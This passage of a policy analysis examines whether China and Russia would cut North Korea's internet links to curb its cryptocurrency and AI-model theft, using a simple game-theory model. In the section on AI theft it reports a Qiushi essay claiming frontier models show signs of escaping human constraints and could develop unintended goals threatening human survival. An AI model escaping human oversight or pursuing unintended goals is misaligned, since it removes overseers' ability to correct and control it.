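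Brooks's appeal to China's reputation has been the least successful. In the decade since, China has tolerated the programmers with little visible loss of standing in cyber diplomacy. It supported the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The treaty requires its members to preserve electronic evidence and respond to each other's requests for it. Bae sees it as a test of whether China will act on its support. Preserving China Unicom's traffic records after a theft would be a much smaller favour than cutting the link, and Beijing could agree to it without taking a position on North Korea's guilt.

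### Pressure that nobody would see

China or Russia may already have used its link in ways that left no public trace. A Chinese diplomat could warn Pyongyang privately, or China Unicom could block a few addresses for a week. Neither would change the BGP data, and North Korea would have no reason to announce either one.

Nautilus Institute's *Strategic Negligence and the Sony Sideshow* suggested that the White House might be counting on China to act on its own against North Korea's cyber capacities, either from annoyance or to prevent an American attack on equipment in China. When North Korea's internet failed in December 2014, some analysts suspected China. James Lewis, an American cyber policy expert, thought this unlikely because China had other ways to show its displeasure. China Unicom told AFP it had no information it could disclose.

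North Korea's known cryptocurrency thefts grew in 2025 and again in 2026, so if China or Russia privately told it to stop stealing, the demand failed. But a warning to leave Chinese or Russian companies alone could have worked without slowing that growth. The Shenyang case shows that some pressure does happen in private, since it became public only because sources spoke to South Korea's Yonhap news agency.

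### Why two carriers are harder to move than one

Even if both governments wanted the hacking to stop, each would have to consider what the other would do. In a simple game, China and Russia each choose between cutting their link and staying connected. If both cut, each gains b from the reduction in hacking and loses c from angering North Korea and no longer being able to monitor its traffic. If only one cuts, North Korea moves to the other carrier and the hacking continues. The country that cut loses c, and the one that stayed connected gains g in influence over Pyongyang.

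| | Russia cuts | Russia stays connected |
|---|---|---|
| **China cuts** | Each gets b − c | China gets −c, Russia gets g |
| **China stays connected** | China gets g, Russia gets −c | Each gets 0 |

As a purely illustrative example, let b = 3, c = 1 and g = 1. A government that expects the other to cut gains 2 by cutting too and only 1 by staying connected, so joint action can hold. But doing nothing is also stable, because a government that cuts alone loses 1. Each government's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to cut. If China thinks Russia will cut with probability q, cutting is worth 3q − 1 to China on average and staying connected is worth q, so China does better by cutting only if q is above one half.

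If g = 3, joint action fails. A government that expects the other to cut its link gets 2 by cutting too and 3 by staying connected. Both therefore stay connected and get nothing, although each would get 2 if both cut. In general, joint action can hold only if b − c is at least g.

Cooperation could be easier to sustain if the two governments faced the choice every month and any betrayal ended the cooperation for good. With g = 3, a government that betrays the other gains 3 once, while one that keeps cooperating gains 2 every month. Cooperation can then last if each government values a gain next month at least one third as much as the same gain this month. Each would also need to catch cheating quickly. BGP data would show a restored Star JV route within minutes, but not a private line or a Russian address range lent to a North Korean office.

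The real value of g is unknown, but there are signs that it isn't small. Kong's account of Beijing's unease suggests that both patrons care about influence in Pyongyang. North Korea has also encouraged the competition. Observers of the 2017 link quoted by The Register thought the country had grown wary of China's leverage as its only provider. A second carrier gave North Korea a backup and gave each patron a reason not to cut its link first.

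So far b has stood for the benefit if all North Korean hacking depended on the links. Much of it doesn't, because some hackers work abroad. If only a share h of the hacking needs the links, a joint cut is worth 3h:

| Share of hacking that needs the links | Benefit b | Gain to each if both cut | Can joint action hold with g = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
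| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | No, staying connected pays more |
| 33% | 1.0 | 0 | No, there is nothing to gain |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 | No, both would lose |

With these numbers, joint action needs at least two thirds of the hacking to depend on the links. Below one third, it isn't worthwhile even if each government trusts the other completely. The share that depends on them would probably fall during a long shutdown, as North Korea sent more operators abroad.

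The United States could change the result by offering each government something, such as relief from a sanction or a concession in another dispute, on condition that both cut their links. At a share of 50%, the offer to each would need to be worth at least 0.5. It would need to be much larger if Beijing and Moscow put little value on stopping thefts from American companies, as their record suggests.

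The table applies to denying North Korea the use of the links. A joint threat by China and Russia to cut them could also restrain hackers abroad, but North Korea would know how much each government stood to gain by not carrying it out.

### Whether AI theft would change their minds

The theft of a powerful AI model might matter more to Beijing and Moscow than the theft of American cryptocurrency, because North Korea could use the model against them. WannaCry damaged Chinese computers, the Shenyang suspect allegedly stole Chinese drone secrets, and a UN panel found that North Korean hackers had kept access to Russian systems. A model that found software flaws faster would also help with this kind of hacking.

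Chinese official writing also expresses more concern about AI in general than it used to. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan on the global governance of AI. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay also describes automated AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026 and argues that no country can control such dangers alone. An American diplomat could quote the essay when asking China to help keep a stolen model out of North Korea.

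The essay never mentions North Korea or stolen weights, however. It criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Policing an ally to protect American trade secrets is far more sensitive than any of these. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI development.

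Misuse by people may be a better basis for a request to Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use the technology to tear society apart. A hacking state with a stolen model closely fits that worry. After meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The request could be raised as part of that agreement, though the short Chinese record of the meeting gives little further detail.

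China's own AI policy weakens the argument that Beijing should act because a capable hacking model would be dangerous in North Korea's hands. Zhou Li's article on the state of AI, *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), describes how three leading Chinese developers publish the full weights of their best models. The licence terms are unlikely to deter a North Korean hacking unit. One of these models, GLM-5.3, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. If Beijing were greatly worried about North Korea having such a model, it would have reason to restrict these releases first. A stolen American model would give North Korea only the abilities that the best free model lacks.

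The victims would also be American companies that compete with Chinese ones, so China would be annoying Pyongyang to protect its rivals' lead. China might hope to receive a copy of a stolen model. With the weights, a Chinese developer could study how the model was built and query it without limit, instead of opening large numbers of accounts to distil it. China's developers are already close to the frontier, so a copy would be useful but not decisive. Russia is further behind and could gain more, although it would still need chips to run the model. North Korea already trades shells and soldiers for Russian help, and it could trade a stolen model in a similar way. There is no public evidence that North Korea has offered one to either country.

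In the game, hope of sharing the model would raise g, because the patron that stayed connected would be first in line for a copy. Fear of the model would raise b. But the weights don't have to cross the links, so a cut might stop only a small share of the theft. If fear doubled the full benefit to 6 and only 20% of the activity needed the links, each country would gain 0.2 from a joint cut, far less than from staying connected even at g = 1.

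Beijing would have a much stronger motive to act if North Korea stole an unreleased model from a Chinese company. Going by the Shenyang case, it would probably send the police before involving China Unicom.
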